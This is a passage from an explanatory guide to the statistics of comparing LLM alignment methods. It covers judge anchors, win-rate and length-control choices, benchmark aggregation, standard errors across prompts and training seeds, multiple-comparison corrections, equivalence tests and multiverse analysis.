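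A mid-ranked anchor works best because models are most likely to get different verdicts when about half of them beat it. Suppose a share $p$ of the models beat the anchor on a prompt. Two models picked at random then get different verdicts with a probability of about $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% if half the models beat the anchor but only 18% if a tenth of them do. When both models get the same verdict, the prompt doesn't help to rank them. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Some of those prompts still helped to rank models because the judges distinguished clear losses from slight ones, but only 45% of the comparisons against o3 helped to rank two models, compared with 61% for o3-mini, the best anchor.

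Don-Yehiya and colleagues then worked out how many prompts a researcher needs. Suppose method A gets the better verdict on 55% of the prompts that separate it from method B. For an 80% chance of detecting this edge with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of informative prompts must be

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 617$$

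With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of prompts are informative, so the benchmark would need 617/0.45, or 1,372 prompts, to detect a 55% edge. It has only 750. Even with o3-mini as the anchor, it would need 1,012. A test that also uses the size of each win lowers the requirement for an average anchor from 1,143 to 930, which is still too many. A 60% edge is much easier to detect and requires 341 prompts with o3. These figures are slightly optimistic because they assume a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the new method is worse. By the same formula, a two-sided test of the 55% edge would need about 1,740 prompts with o3.

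More prompts would not make o3 a good anchor. The average anchor reached the all-pairs method's level of agreement with the human ranking at around 600 prompts, but o3 was still far below that level with all 750.

Whether an anchor is mediocre depends on the models being ranked. o3-mini suits these 22 models well but is far too strong for the 8-billion-parameter models that Qu and colleagues re-scored. SimPO and DPO beat o3-mini so rarely that, ignoring ties, their verdicts could have differed on at most about 4% of prompts, or about 20 of 500.

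For a paper that proposes one new method, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend that the judge compare the new method's answers directly with those of the method it is supposed to improve on, instead of comparing both with an outside anchor such as GPT-4 Turbo. This takes half as many verdicts, and every verdict except a tie helps show which method is better. With three models, comparing all pairs takes as many verdicts as using an anchor. However, the results of direct comparison can't be compared with published leaderboard scores. The two designs can also disagree, because judges' preferences are sometimes circular, so A may do better than B against GPT-4 Turbo and still lose to B. In that case, a reader deciding whether to replace B with A should rely on the direct comparison.

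### Win rates, Bradley–Terry scores and ties

The simplest summary of a set of verdicts is the win rate. The main alternative is to fit a Bradley–Terry score $s$ to each model, so that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$.

If every model faces the same anchor on the same prompts, Bradley-Terry scores rank the models exactly as win rates do, but they change the gaps between models. With the anchor's score set to 0, a model with a win rate of $w$ gets a score of $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the score, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, even though the increase in win rate is smaller. A paper comparing how much a new method helps different starting models could therefore reach opposite conclusions on the two scales.

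Bradley–Terry scores are more useful than win rates when models face different opponents. Suppose one model beats a strong opponent (score 1) 60% of the time and another beats a weak opponent (score −1) 70% of the time. The second model has the higher win rate, but its score is only −0.15, while the first model's is 1.41. But Bradley–Terry scores assume that a single scale describes all the models. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, all three get the same score, which hides the cycle.

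Ties matter more than the choice between these two summaries. In the made-up example below, a judge has compared each of two methods, C and D, with an anchor on 100 prompts.

| | C | D | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, ties, losses | 20, 70, 10 | 50, 14, 36 | |
| Ties count as half a win | 55.0% | 57.0% | D |
| Ties left out | 66.7% | 58.1% | C |
| Outright wins only | 20.0% | 50.0% | D |

Counting ties as half a win treats them as evidence that the answers are equally good. Leaving them out assumes that the remaining prompts represent the rest, which is doubtful for C, where only 30 remain. Counting only outright wins treats a tie as no better than a loss. The half-win rule is the most sensible default, since it keeps all the prompts and gives two identical models 50%. But many ties may reflect only position bias, so a paper should report the counts of wins, ties and losses as well as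 the rate.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

For their length correction, Dubois and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry rule and add two terms. For model $m$, anchor $b$ and prompt $x$:

$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_x}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

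Here $\theta$ is a model's general quality and $\Delta_x$ is the length of its answer minus the length of the anchor's. Dividing by the standard deviation of these differences puts them on a common scale. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly the verdicts on the model depend on length. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $\psi$ allows difficulty to affect some models more than others.

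Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model leaves the old scores unchanged. To get the adjusted score, they set $\Delta_x$ to 0 for every prompt. The tanh of 0 is 0, so the whole length term vanishes:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \operatorname*{mean}_x \; \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

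Suppose the model and prompt terms add up to −0.4 for a given prompt, $\phi_m = 0.6$, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the anchor's. The length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, so the predicted chance of winning is 51%. Without the length term it is 40%.

The fitting procedure also penalizes large values of $\phi_m$, to stop people from inflating a model's score by cutting its worst answers to a few characters. Without the penalty, the regression would attribute those losses to the answers' shortness and adjust for them. When Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers this way, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the adjusted one was 25.9%. The penalty lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

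The main evidence for length correction is that it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though this improvement is suggestive rather than conclusive (p = 0.07).

A more serious concern is that the regression is fitted to the lengths models happened to produce, not to lengths varied by experiment. $\phi_m$ is estimated from whether a model wins more often on the prompts where its answers are relatively long. Those may be the prompts where its answers contain more useful content, in which case the correction removes credit for real quality as well as for padding. If a model's answers are longer than the anchor's on nearly every prompt, there are also hardly any equal-length comparisons in the data, so the adjusted score is an extrapolation.

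Length correction does not remove all of the effect of length on scores. Asking Claude 2.1 to answer in as much detail as possible raised its length-controlled win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length moved one Llama-3 model's length-corrected score between 23% and 29%. Alignment papers often report gains of this size as the benefit of a new training method.

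### When the two win rates disagree

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) propose SamPO in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. This DPO variant samples the same number of tokens from the winning and losing answers so that a difference in length can't bias the loss. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five values of β.

| β | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Mean of five other benchmarks | Answer length (tokens) |
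|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.8 | **33.1** | 61.6 | 317 |
| 0.05 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 61.9 | 396 |
| 0.1 | 27.9 | 29.1 | **61.9** | 420 |
| 0.3 | **28.2** | 28.5 | 61.2 | 422 |
| 0.5 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 61.4 | 424 |

The β setting with the best length-controlled score has the worst raw score. A team that tunes β on one score and reports the other may therefore understate how well its own method, or a competing one, performs.

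Length correction can also reverse the ranking of two methods. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends SimPO to learn from one winning and three losing answers per prompt. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the extended method had a higher raw win rate than SimPO (40.5% vs. 31.9%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (21.9% vs. 29.0%). Across three evaluation runs, the standard deviations were at most 0.6 points, so scoring noise can't explain the reversal.

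Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, avoid the regression. For their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, one for each length band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with the reference from the same band.

They used it to measure how much of DPO's gain comes from longer answers. DPO lengthened the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model from 204 words to 283 on average. Its gain over the SFT model was 4.7 points against AlpacaEval's usual reference answers and 3.2 against length-matched ones. The gain fell from 6.5 points to 5.1 for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the 70-billion-parameter model. By this measure, length accounts for between a sixth and a third of DPO's gain. But the share depends on whether the gain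 is measured in points or in odds, because the SFT models also score higher against length-matched references. For the smallest model, DPO multiplied the odds of winning by 2.4 in the ordinary comparison and by 1.6 in the matched one, which is a much steeper drop than in points.

### Whether length is a nuisance

Hu and colleagues argue that length affects verdicts mainly because longer answers contain more information, and that correcting for length afterward is unreliable. They had people compare GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with answers it wrote under three special instructions. The "Enhanced" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. All figures are win rates.

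| Instruction | People, usual references | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, length-matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Length control is meant to estimate the win rate at equal length, so the last column is a fairer target for it than the first, where people compared answers of unequal length. Against the last column, the length-controlled rates are off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points and the raw rates by 13.6, 9.8 and 11.3. The correction is therefore better than none for this purpose, though an error of 9.5 points is larger than most gains in alignment papers. Hu and colleagues treat the correction as a failure based on the first column, where the raw rates are within about 5 points of the human ones and the length-controlled rates are off by 7 to 24.

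The first column also shows that people disliked the concise answers at least as much as the judge did, so people as well as language models can prefer longer answers. The preference may be for content rather than length, because concise answers probably leave out things that people wanted.

The right measure depends on the claim. Someone choosing a model for a chat product should look at the raw win rate, ideally from human judges, because it reflects the answers the model will actually write. A claim that a training method improves the content of answers needs some control for length. A simple check, which neither win rate provides, is to instruct the baseline model to write answers as long as the new method's and then compare the two directly. If that one-sentence instruction closes the gap, the gain doesn't require the new training method.

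Many prompts have no correct response length to control for. A request for a summary could call for one sentence or a page. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* therefore favors putting a length limit in the prompt, which makes the required length part of the task.

### Averaging across benchmarks

Suppose method A scores 24, 14 and 60 on three benchmarks and method B scores 21, 17 and 58. Scores on these benchmarks typically vary between models by 4, 2 and 4 points, respectively.

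| Rule | A | B | Ahead | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 32.7 | 32.0 | A | A point is worth the same on every benchmark |
| Mean after dividing by the spread | 9.33 | 9.42 | B | A gain of one typical spread is worth the same on every benchmark |
| Worst score | 14 | 17 | B | Strength on one benchmark can't make up for weakness on another |
| Benchmarks won | 2 | 1 | A | The size of a lead doesn't matter |

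A leads by 3 points on the first benchmark, trails by 3 on the second and leads by 2 on the third. Dividing by the spreads gives the second benchmark twice the weight of each of the others, which puts B ahead.

The plain mean works badly when scales differ. A large improvement on MT-Bench's ten-point scale hardly moves an average that also includes percentages. Dividing each score by the spread on its benchmark fixes this, but if that spread is the standard deviation among the models in the paper, adding or removing a weak baseline changes the weights. In this example, A regains the lead once the second spread exceeds 2.4 points.

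The worst-score rule has a different weakness, which is that it judges methods by the benchmark with the lowest scores, and that may only be the hardest one. Comparing each method's smallest gain over the SFT model is usually fairer and can reverse the result. If the SFT model scored 20, 8 and 57, A's smallest gain would be 3 points and B's would be 1.

Lu and colleagues' results include a real example of a misleading mean. On Llama-3, training with DPO and supervised fine-tuning together averaged 65.2 over five benchmarks, compared with 62.8 for DPO alone. The combined method scored 14 points higher on IFEval, which tests formatting instructions, but it tied on one other benchmark and did slightly worse on the remaining three. Without IFEval, DPO alone would have had the higher mean.

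### Dropping a benchmark

Leaving out a benchmark is also an aggregation choice, because it gives that benchmark a weight of zero. In the three-benchmark example, dropping the first benchmark puts B ahead on the mean (37.5 to 37), dropping the second extends A's lead to 2.5 points, and dropping the third produces a tie. A researcher could therefore choose a subset that favors either method.

Real benchmarks disagree by more than this. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO and with DPO, SimPO scored 8.9 points higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 but 6.2 points lower on Arena-Hard. Of the 11 Llama-3 models that Lu and colleagues tested, the SimPO model released by Meng and colleagues had the highest length-controlled score and the lowest mean on the other five benchmarks. That model was trained on different data from most of the others, so the comparison doesn't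 isolate the effect of the method, but it shows how much a model's ranking depends on which benchmarks are included.

A benchmark may be worth dropping because it is too hard or too easy to separate the models, because its answers may have leaked into the training data, or because its judge no longer exists, as with the Arena-Hard results that Qu and colleagues set aside. One inconsistent grade is a weaker reason. Wang and colleagues trust MT-Bench less partly because the judge gave the same model a 5 and then a 4 on the same question, but MT-Bench averages 160 grades, so a one-point change in one of them moves the final score by less than 0.01. Its failure to separate similar models is a much stronger objection. Wang and colleagues rightly report the MT-Bench scores anyway, so readers can disagree with their assessment.

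### Declaring the aggregate in advance

The safest approach is to write down the scoring rules in a dated public file before looking at any test result. They should cover these points:

1. **Opponent.** For two or three methods, have the judge compare them directly. For a longer ranking, pick an anchor of middling strength and check it on development prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that ten prompts and at least three models were enough to spot the worst anchors. Report the share of informative comparisons.
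2. **Ties.** Count them as half a win and publish the wins, ties and losses.
3. **Length.** Name either the raw or the length-controlled win rate as the main measure, with a reason that follows from the paper's claim. Tune on the same measure. Report the other one too, along with average answer lengths.
4. **Benchmarks.** List them all, with the conditions under which any of them will be dropped. A condition such as "every method scores below 5%" is acceptable because it doesn't depend on which method wins. Publish the scores of dropped benchmarks.
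5. **Weights.** Choose the averaging rule and say why it fits. If it divides by a spread, calculate that spread from previously published models, so that the paper's own baselines can't change it.
6. **Disagreement.** Decide what to conclude if the main measure and another reasonable one favor different methods. Usually the honest conclusion is that each method is better at something, with the full table of scores to show what.

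If a researcher finds a problem later, they can still change a rule, provided they report the result under both the old and new rules.

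## Deciding whether a difference is larger than chance

Suppose a judge prefers method A's answer to the baseline model's on 22% of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and method B's on 18%. Whether A would keep its 4-point lead in a repeat depends on which parts of the experiment the researcher repeats. The scores would change if the researcher drew different prompts, sampled new answers, had the judge compare the answers again, or retrained both models.

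### What a printed interval covers

AlpacaEval's software prints a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. It calculates this from how much the verdicts vary between prompts. Each verdict comes from one sampled answer and one ruling by the judge, so the standard error also includes the random variation in both.

| Source of variation | Covered by the printed error? |
|---|---|
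| Which prompts were drawn | Yes |
| How the answers were sampled | Yes, if each prompt has its own random draw |
| How the judge ruled | Random wavering yes, a different judge or different instructions no |
| How training turned out | No |

Arena-Hard's confidence intervals also exclude variation from training. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) surveyed ten benchmarks and found that none separated out the error due to prompt wording or temperature.

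Some teams run the whole evaluation several times and report the standard deviation of the scores. If the prompts stay the same, this leaves out the variation from the choice of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and give the same answers on every run. The standard deviation across runs is zero, but a new set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5 points.

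### Unpaired and paired comparisons

If the two win rates came from separate sets of prompts, their errors would be independent and the variances would add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1716 + 0.1476}{805}} \approx 0.020$$

The standard error is 2.0 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points and only just excludes zero.

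But both methods answered the same prompts, and some prompts are hard for both. Suppose both methods win on 10% of prompts, only A wins on 12%, only B wins on 8%, and neither wins on 70%. Only the 20% of prompts where the results differ can separate the methods. Let $d_i$ be A's score minus B's on prompt $i$, and $\bar d$ the average of these differences:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.12 + 0.08 - 0.04^2}{805}} \approx 0.016$$

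The interval narrows to between 0.9 and 7.1 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no extra data. A reader who has only the two published win rates can't calculate the narrower interval, because that requires the verdicts for each prompt.

The first expression for the paired error also works for AlpacaEval's graded verdicts, which are probabilities between 0 and 1, but the shortcut with percentages does not. Graded scores vary less than wins and losses, because a verdict of 0.6 is closer to the average than a 1 would be. For SimPO's raw win rate of 20.8% on Mistral-Base, the win-or-loss formula gives an error of 1.4 points, while the SimPO paper reports 1.2.

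The length-controlled win rate comes from a regression, so neither formula applies. A researcher can instead use a bootstrap, which means drawing 805 prompts with replacement, keeping both methods' verdicts on each prompt together, refitting both regressions and recording the difference in win rate. After repeating this 1,000 times, the standard deviation of the recorded differences is the standard error.

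If each model answers every prompt five times, the researcher should average the five scores for each prompt before using the formula, because treating all 4,025 scores as separate prompts would make the error look too small. MT-Bench's two turns per question raise the same problem. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct error was three times the error calculated by treating the questions as independent.

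Extra answers per prompt reduce only the part of the error that comes from sampling. Wang found that, on tests with right and wrong answers, this part is usually larger than the part that comes from the choice of questions. The same seems plausible for the worked example. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which is typical of repeated AlpacaEval runs, sampling accounts for about 1.6 of the 2.5 squared points of variance in the difference. Five answers per prompt would then lower the paired error from 1.6 points to 1.1.

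### Adding the variation between training runs

Everything so far concerns two particular trained models. That is enough for someone deciding which of two released models to use. A claim that method A is better than method B also has to hold when both are trained again. If the scores of the two methods vary between training runs with standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, and each method has $R$ runs, then

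$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 + \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{R}}$$

With one run each and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.57^2 + 4 + 4}$, or about 3.2 points. The interval for A's lead now runs from −2.3 to 10.3, so the gain is no longer distinguishable from chance.

Adding prompts hardly helps because, as Wang points out, one training seed affects the model's answers to all the prompts together, so a longer test does not average out the effect of an unlucky seed. The table shows the worked example under five designs. The last column gives the true gain that each design would detect 80% of the time.

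| Design | Standard error | 95% interval | Detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, training ignored | 2.0 | 0.1 to 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Paired, training ignored | 1.6 | 0.9 to 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Paired, one training run each | 3.2 | −2.3 to 10.3 | 9.1 |
| The same with 8,050 prompts | 2.9 | −1.6 to 9.6 | 8.0 |
| The same with 805 prompts and five runs each | 1.7 | 0.7 to 7.3 | 4.7 |

In the last row, each run also samples new answers, so averaging over five runs reduces that part of the error too.

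The result depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 2 points between runs. With one run each, A's lead stays significant only if that standard deviation is below about 0.9. Measured values fall on both sides of this threshold. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* reports 0.3 to 0.5 points. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, DPO's scores on a math test had a standard deviation of 0.6 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the two runs with a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4%. A standard deviation measured between runs also includes some variation from answer sampling, which the paired error already counts. Removing that overlap would lower the total from 3.2 points to about 3.0, which would not change the conclusion.

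SimPO's 8.3-point lead in raw win rate on Mistral-Base would pass this test. The lead has an unpaired standard error of 1.6 points, and adding 2 points of variation between training runs for each model gives an interval from 2.0 to 14.6. The 2.6-point lead on Llama-3-Instruct would not pass, because variation between training runs alone gives it a standard error of 2.8 points.

### Estimating the spread from a few runs

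A few runs give a poor estimate of how much scores vary between runs. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two SimPO runs scored 57.0% and 55.0% on the questions with four events, even though both scored 57.2% overall. Two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and 35.0% and 41.5% on the four-event questions. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be up to 32 times the one estimated from two runs. With five runs, it could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

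To allow for this, a researcher replaces 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution. For paired gains, it is 4.30 with three seeds and 2.78 with five. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) includes a small DPO experiment that compares training on prompts where judges disagree against training on random prompts. Over three seeds, the gains were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The mean is 0.023 with a standard error of 0.011, so an interval calculated with 1.96 just excludes zero. Using 4.30 instead gives an interval from about −0.02 to 0.07, which includes zero. The first seed alone would have shown a gain 50% larger than the mean.

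Training both methods with the same seeds can make a small number of runs more informative, because some of the same chance factors, such as the order of the training data, may then affect both methods. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares two reinforcement-learning methods, VEPO and GRPO, on math. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO's gains over GRPO for three shared seeds were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the runs were unrelated, the gains would have a standard deviation of about 0.8, based on the methods' separate standard deviations of 0.60 and 0.46. Three seeds are too few to establish how much of that reduction is real, but the reduction was similar with the 7-billion-parameter model.

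### The judge as a source of error

In Messing's tests on safety ratings and political-ideology labels, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than standard errors that also accounted for the choice of judge and prompt wording. On the safety benchmark, the three terms involving the judge made up 73% of the variance. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in MT-Bench scores to differences between judges under its default setup.

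These figures describe the error in one model's score, so they probably overstate the problem for a comparison of two methods, where a bias that affects both equally cancels out. Neither study reports how much judges differ in favoring one alignment method over another. The larger error also includes uncertainty about how judges outside the study would score, and Messing found the corrected intervals too wide for claims about a fixed panel.

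A small standard error does not establish what people prefer if the scores come from a biased judge. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly, probably because a small, consistent bias is easier to detect when there is little random disagreement.

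Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which has people label a random subset of the prompts and corrects the full result by the average difference between their scores and the judge's. The correction adds error. Suppose people label 200 of the 805 prompts for both methods, and the squared correlation between human and judge scores is 0.4, the level at which Arawjo considers a judge worth using. The standard error of the gain would then be about 2.6 points before counting variation from training, so a 4-point lead would be inconclusive.

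### Several comparisons at once

A test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference one time in 20 when none exists. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 23%, and with 20 it is 64%.

A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the methods were equal. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold for p-values by the number of tests, m. In Holm's method, the researcher orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with the same 0.05/m, the next with a looser 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In this made-up example, a team tests five DPO variants against DPO. Variant 2 has the p-value from the worked example, calculated with a paired test that ignores variation from training.

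| Variant | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | Both |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | Holm only |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.010 | Not reached | Neither |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.010 | Not reached | Neither |

Four variants would pass without a correction. Holm's method and Bonferroni's both limit the chance of any false finding to 5%, but Holm's always detects at least as many differences, so Bonferroni's main advantage is that it is easier to calculate. Both can be stricter than necessary when the comparisons share prompts. Arawjo's software instead widens the intervals for all pairs together.

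The number of tests should include variants and benchmarks that the team tried and left out of the paper. A full count does not correct for a baseline run that scored unusually low. If the team compares all five variants with the same DPO run, and that run scored 3 points lower than DPO usually does, all five look 3 points better than they are, so the team needs more DPO runs to correct the error.

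### Why the winner's gain is exaggerated

Corrections limit false findings but don't prevent the gains that pass from being overestimated. Suppose a variant is truly 1 point better than DPO, and the standard error is 1.6 points. The result is significant only if the measured gain exceeds 3.1 points, so every significant gain is at least three times the true gain. If papers report only significant gains, the published gains for this variant will average nearly 4 points.

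Picking the best of several variants inflates its score in the same way as picking the best of several seeds. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), an early demonstration of the seed effect, showed that on small datasets the best of many runs differing only in their seeds scored substantially higher than a single run would on average. On some datasets, this was enough for the language model BERT to match newer models without any new method. In both cases, the remedy is to retrain the winner and, ideally, score it on new prompts.

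### When a test finds no difference

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. To have the usual 80% power, the true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors. The significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors, and the other 0.84 is needed for the result to exceed that threshold 80% of the time. In the worked example, with one training run per method, 2.8 standard errors is 9.1 points. If A were 4 points better, the result would be significant only 23% of the time.

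Researchers can overestimate the statistical power of their comparisons. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports that its comparison of DPO variants, with five seeds each, has 80% power to detect a 1-point gain. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If the variants' scores vary as much, a gain would have to be about 4.6 points to be detected with 80% power, and larger still after correcting for multiple tests. Low power is an old problem in the field. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for statistical tests, cites a 2020 finding that many standard language benchmarks are too small to reliably detect the gains that papers claim.

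"No significant difference" may mean only that the experiment was too small to detect one. Suppose a comparison shows a gain of 0.5 points with a standard error of 3.2. The 95% interval runs from −5.8 to 6.8, so either method could be 5 points better.

Showing that two methods are practically equal requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researcher sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test must then reject differences larger than the margin in both directions. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. In the second comparison, that interval runs from −4.8 to 5.8, so the test does not show equivalence even with a margin of 5 points.

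Showing that two methods are equivalent within a small margin can take many training runs and prompts. For two truly equal methods to have an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, the standard error must be at most 1.7, which five runs per method would just achieve. With a margin of 2 points, it must be at most 0.7. In the worked example, no number of training runs could reach that with 805 evaluation prompts, because the choice of prompts alone leaves a standard error of 0.9.

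A one-sided claim, that one method is not much worse than another, is often enough. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, VEPO scored 0.4 points above a third method, AEPO, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.1. The researchers call VEPO competitive rather than better, which is right because the interval makes a deficit of more than 0.3 points unlikely but does not establish a gain.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence bounds fixed in advance with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. An alignment team could run a similar null test on pairs of DPO runs that differ only in their seeds. If clearly more than 5% of these pairs differ significantly at the 5% level, the standard error omits some source of variation. Wang ran this kind of check and found more significant differences between training seeds than expected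 on one question-answering benchmark, but fewer than expected on another benchmark, HellaSwag.

### How often papers report error

Nobody seems to have counted how many preference-optimization papers give error bars or use several training seeds. The nearest figure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Papers that propose training methods may use them more or less often.

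Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, reviewed 85 language-processing papers and judged that more than half used seeds in risky ways. According to Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, 24 of the 85 used a single fixed seed. Bethard also counts comparing methods by varying only the seed as risky, which many people would consider good practice, so the total is not a count of papers without error bars. Zhou and colleagues also showed why one seed can be too few. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, with five seeds on 13 tasks, the standard deviation of its scores ranged from 0.07 to 18 points.

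Recent papers on preference optimization vary widely in how they account for chance. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) gives means and standard deviations over several training runs for its own method and every preference-based baseline. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* uses three seeds, pairwise tests, and a correction for multiple comparisons. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores and addresses chance in one sentence, which gives a typical standard error of 1 to 2%.

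The 95% intervals in the appendix to Kim and colleagues' regret-minimization paper are easy to misread, because they come from five seeds that varied only the sampling of answers, not the training. For RePO with the 4-billion-parameter model, the interval on GSM8K is 89.15 to 89.60, or about 0.2 points either way. The test has only 1,319 questions, and the choice of questions adds an uncertainty of about 1.6 points either way. Variation between training runs would widen the interval further, by an amount that can't be estimated from the five sampling seeds. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores in the main results each come from a single greedy run.

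## How to run a multiverse analysis of an alignment comparison

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run the same comparison under many defensible specifications. This shows how a gain would change with another judge, temperature or length rule, which can't be learned from a standard error.

### Where the method comes from

Multiverse analysis grew out of psychology's trouble reproducing its findings. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analyzing data, such as when to stop collecting it and whom to exclude. They simulated studies with no real effect. A researcher who could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look, control for gender and drop one of three conditions found a significant effect 61% of the time, instead of the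 nominal 5%.

They also ran a real experiment in which twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. According to a standard analysis, the Beatles song made its listeners nearly a year and a half younger. Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure rules as a remedy, such as requiring authors who exclude observations to also report the result with those observations included.

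Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed multiverse analysis, which repeats one analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. They tried it on a study that had reported that fertility affects religiosity in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). Five processing choices, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile, gave 180 combinations. They removed 60 that were inconsistent and ran the other 120, of which only seven gave a significant result.

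Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) introduced the specification curve in *Specification Curve*. They call a specification reasonable if it fits the theory, is expected to be statistically valid and does not duplicate another one in the set. Their method is to list the reasonable specifications, plot all the estimates with the choices that produced them, and test the whole set at once. They applied it to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 were statistically significant.

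Steegen and colleagues varied only data processing. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from several fields, uses "multiverse analysis" for any systematic version of the approach, at any stage of a study. Alignment comparisons need this broader meaning because many of their choices concern how to generate and judge answers.

### Building a grid of 96 specifications

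Suppose a team has trained a new DPO variant, method A, and wants to know whether it beats DPO. This example and its results are made up.

The team first states its claim as one number. Judges compare A's answers directly with DPO's, and the gain is A's win rate minus DPO's. If A wins 53% of comparisons and DPO wins 47%, the gain is 6 points. Every specification has to produce this number in the same unit so that the team can plot all the results on one curve.

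The team then lists every choice made in getting from the trained models to the reported gain, along with the options for each. Short and colleagues suggest asking whether an option would pass peer review if it were the only one used. A wrong chat template would not pass, nor would a judge whose ratings barely match people's. Including such options would make the result look more fragile than it is.

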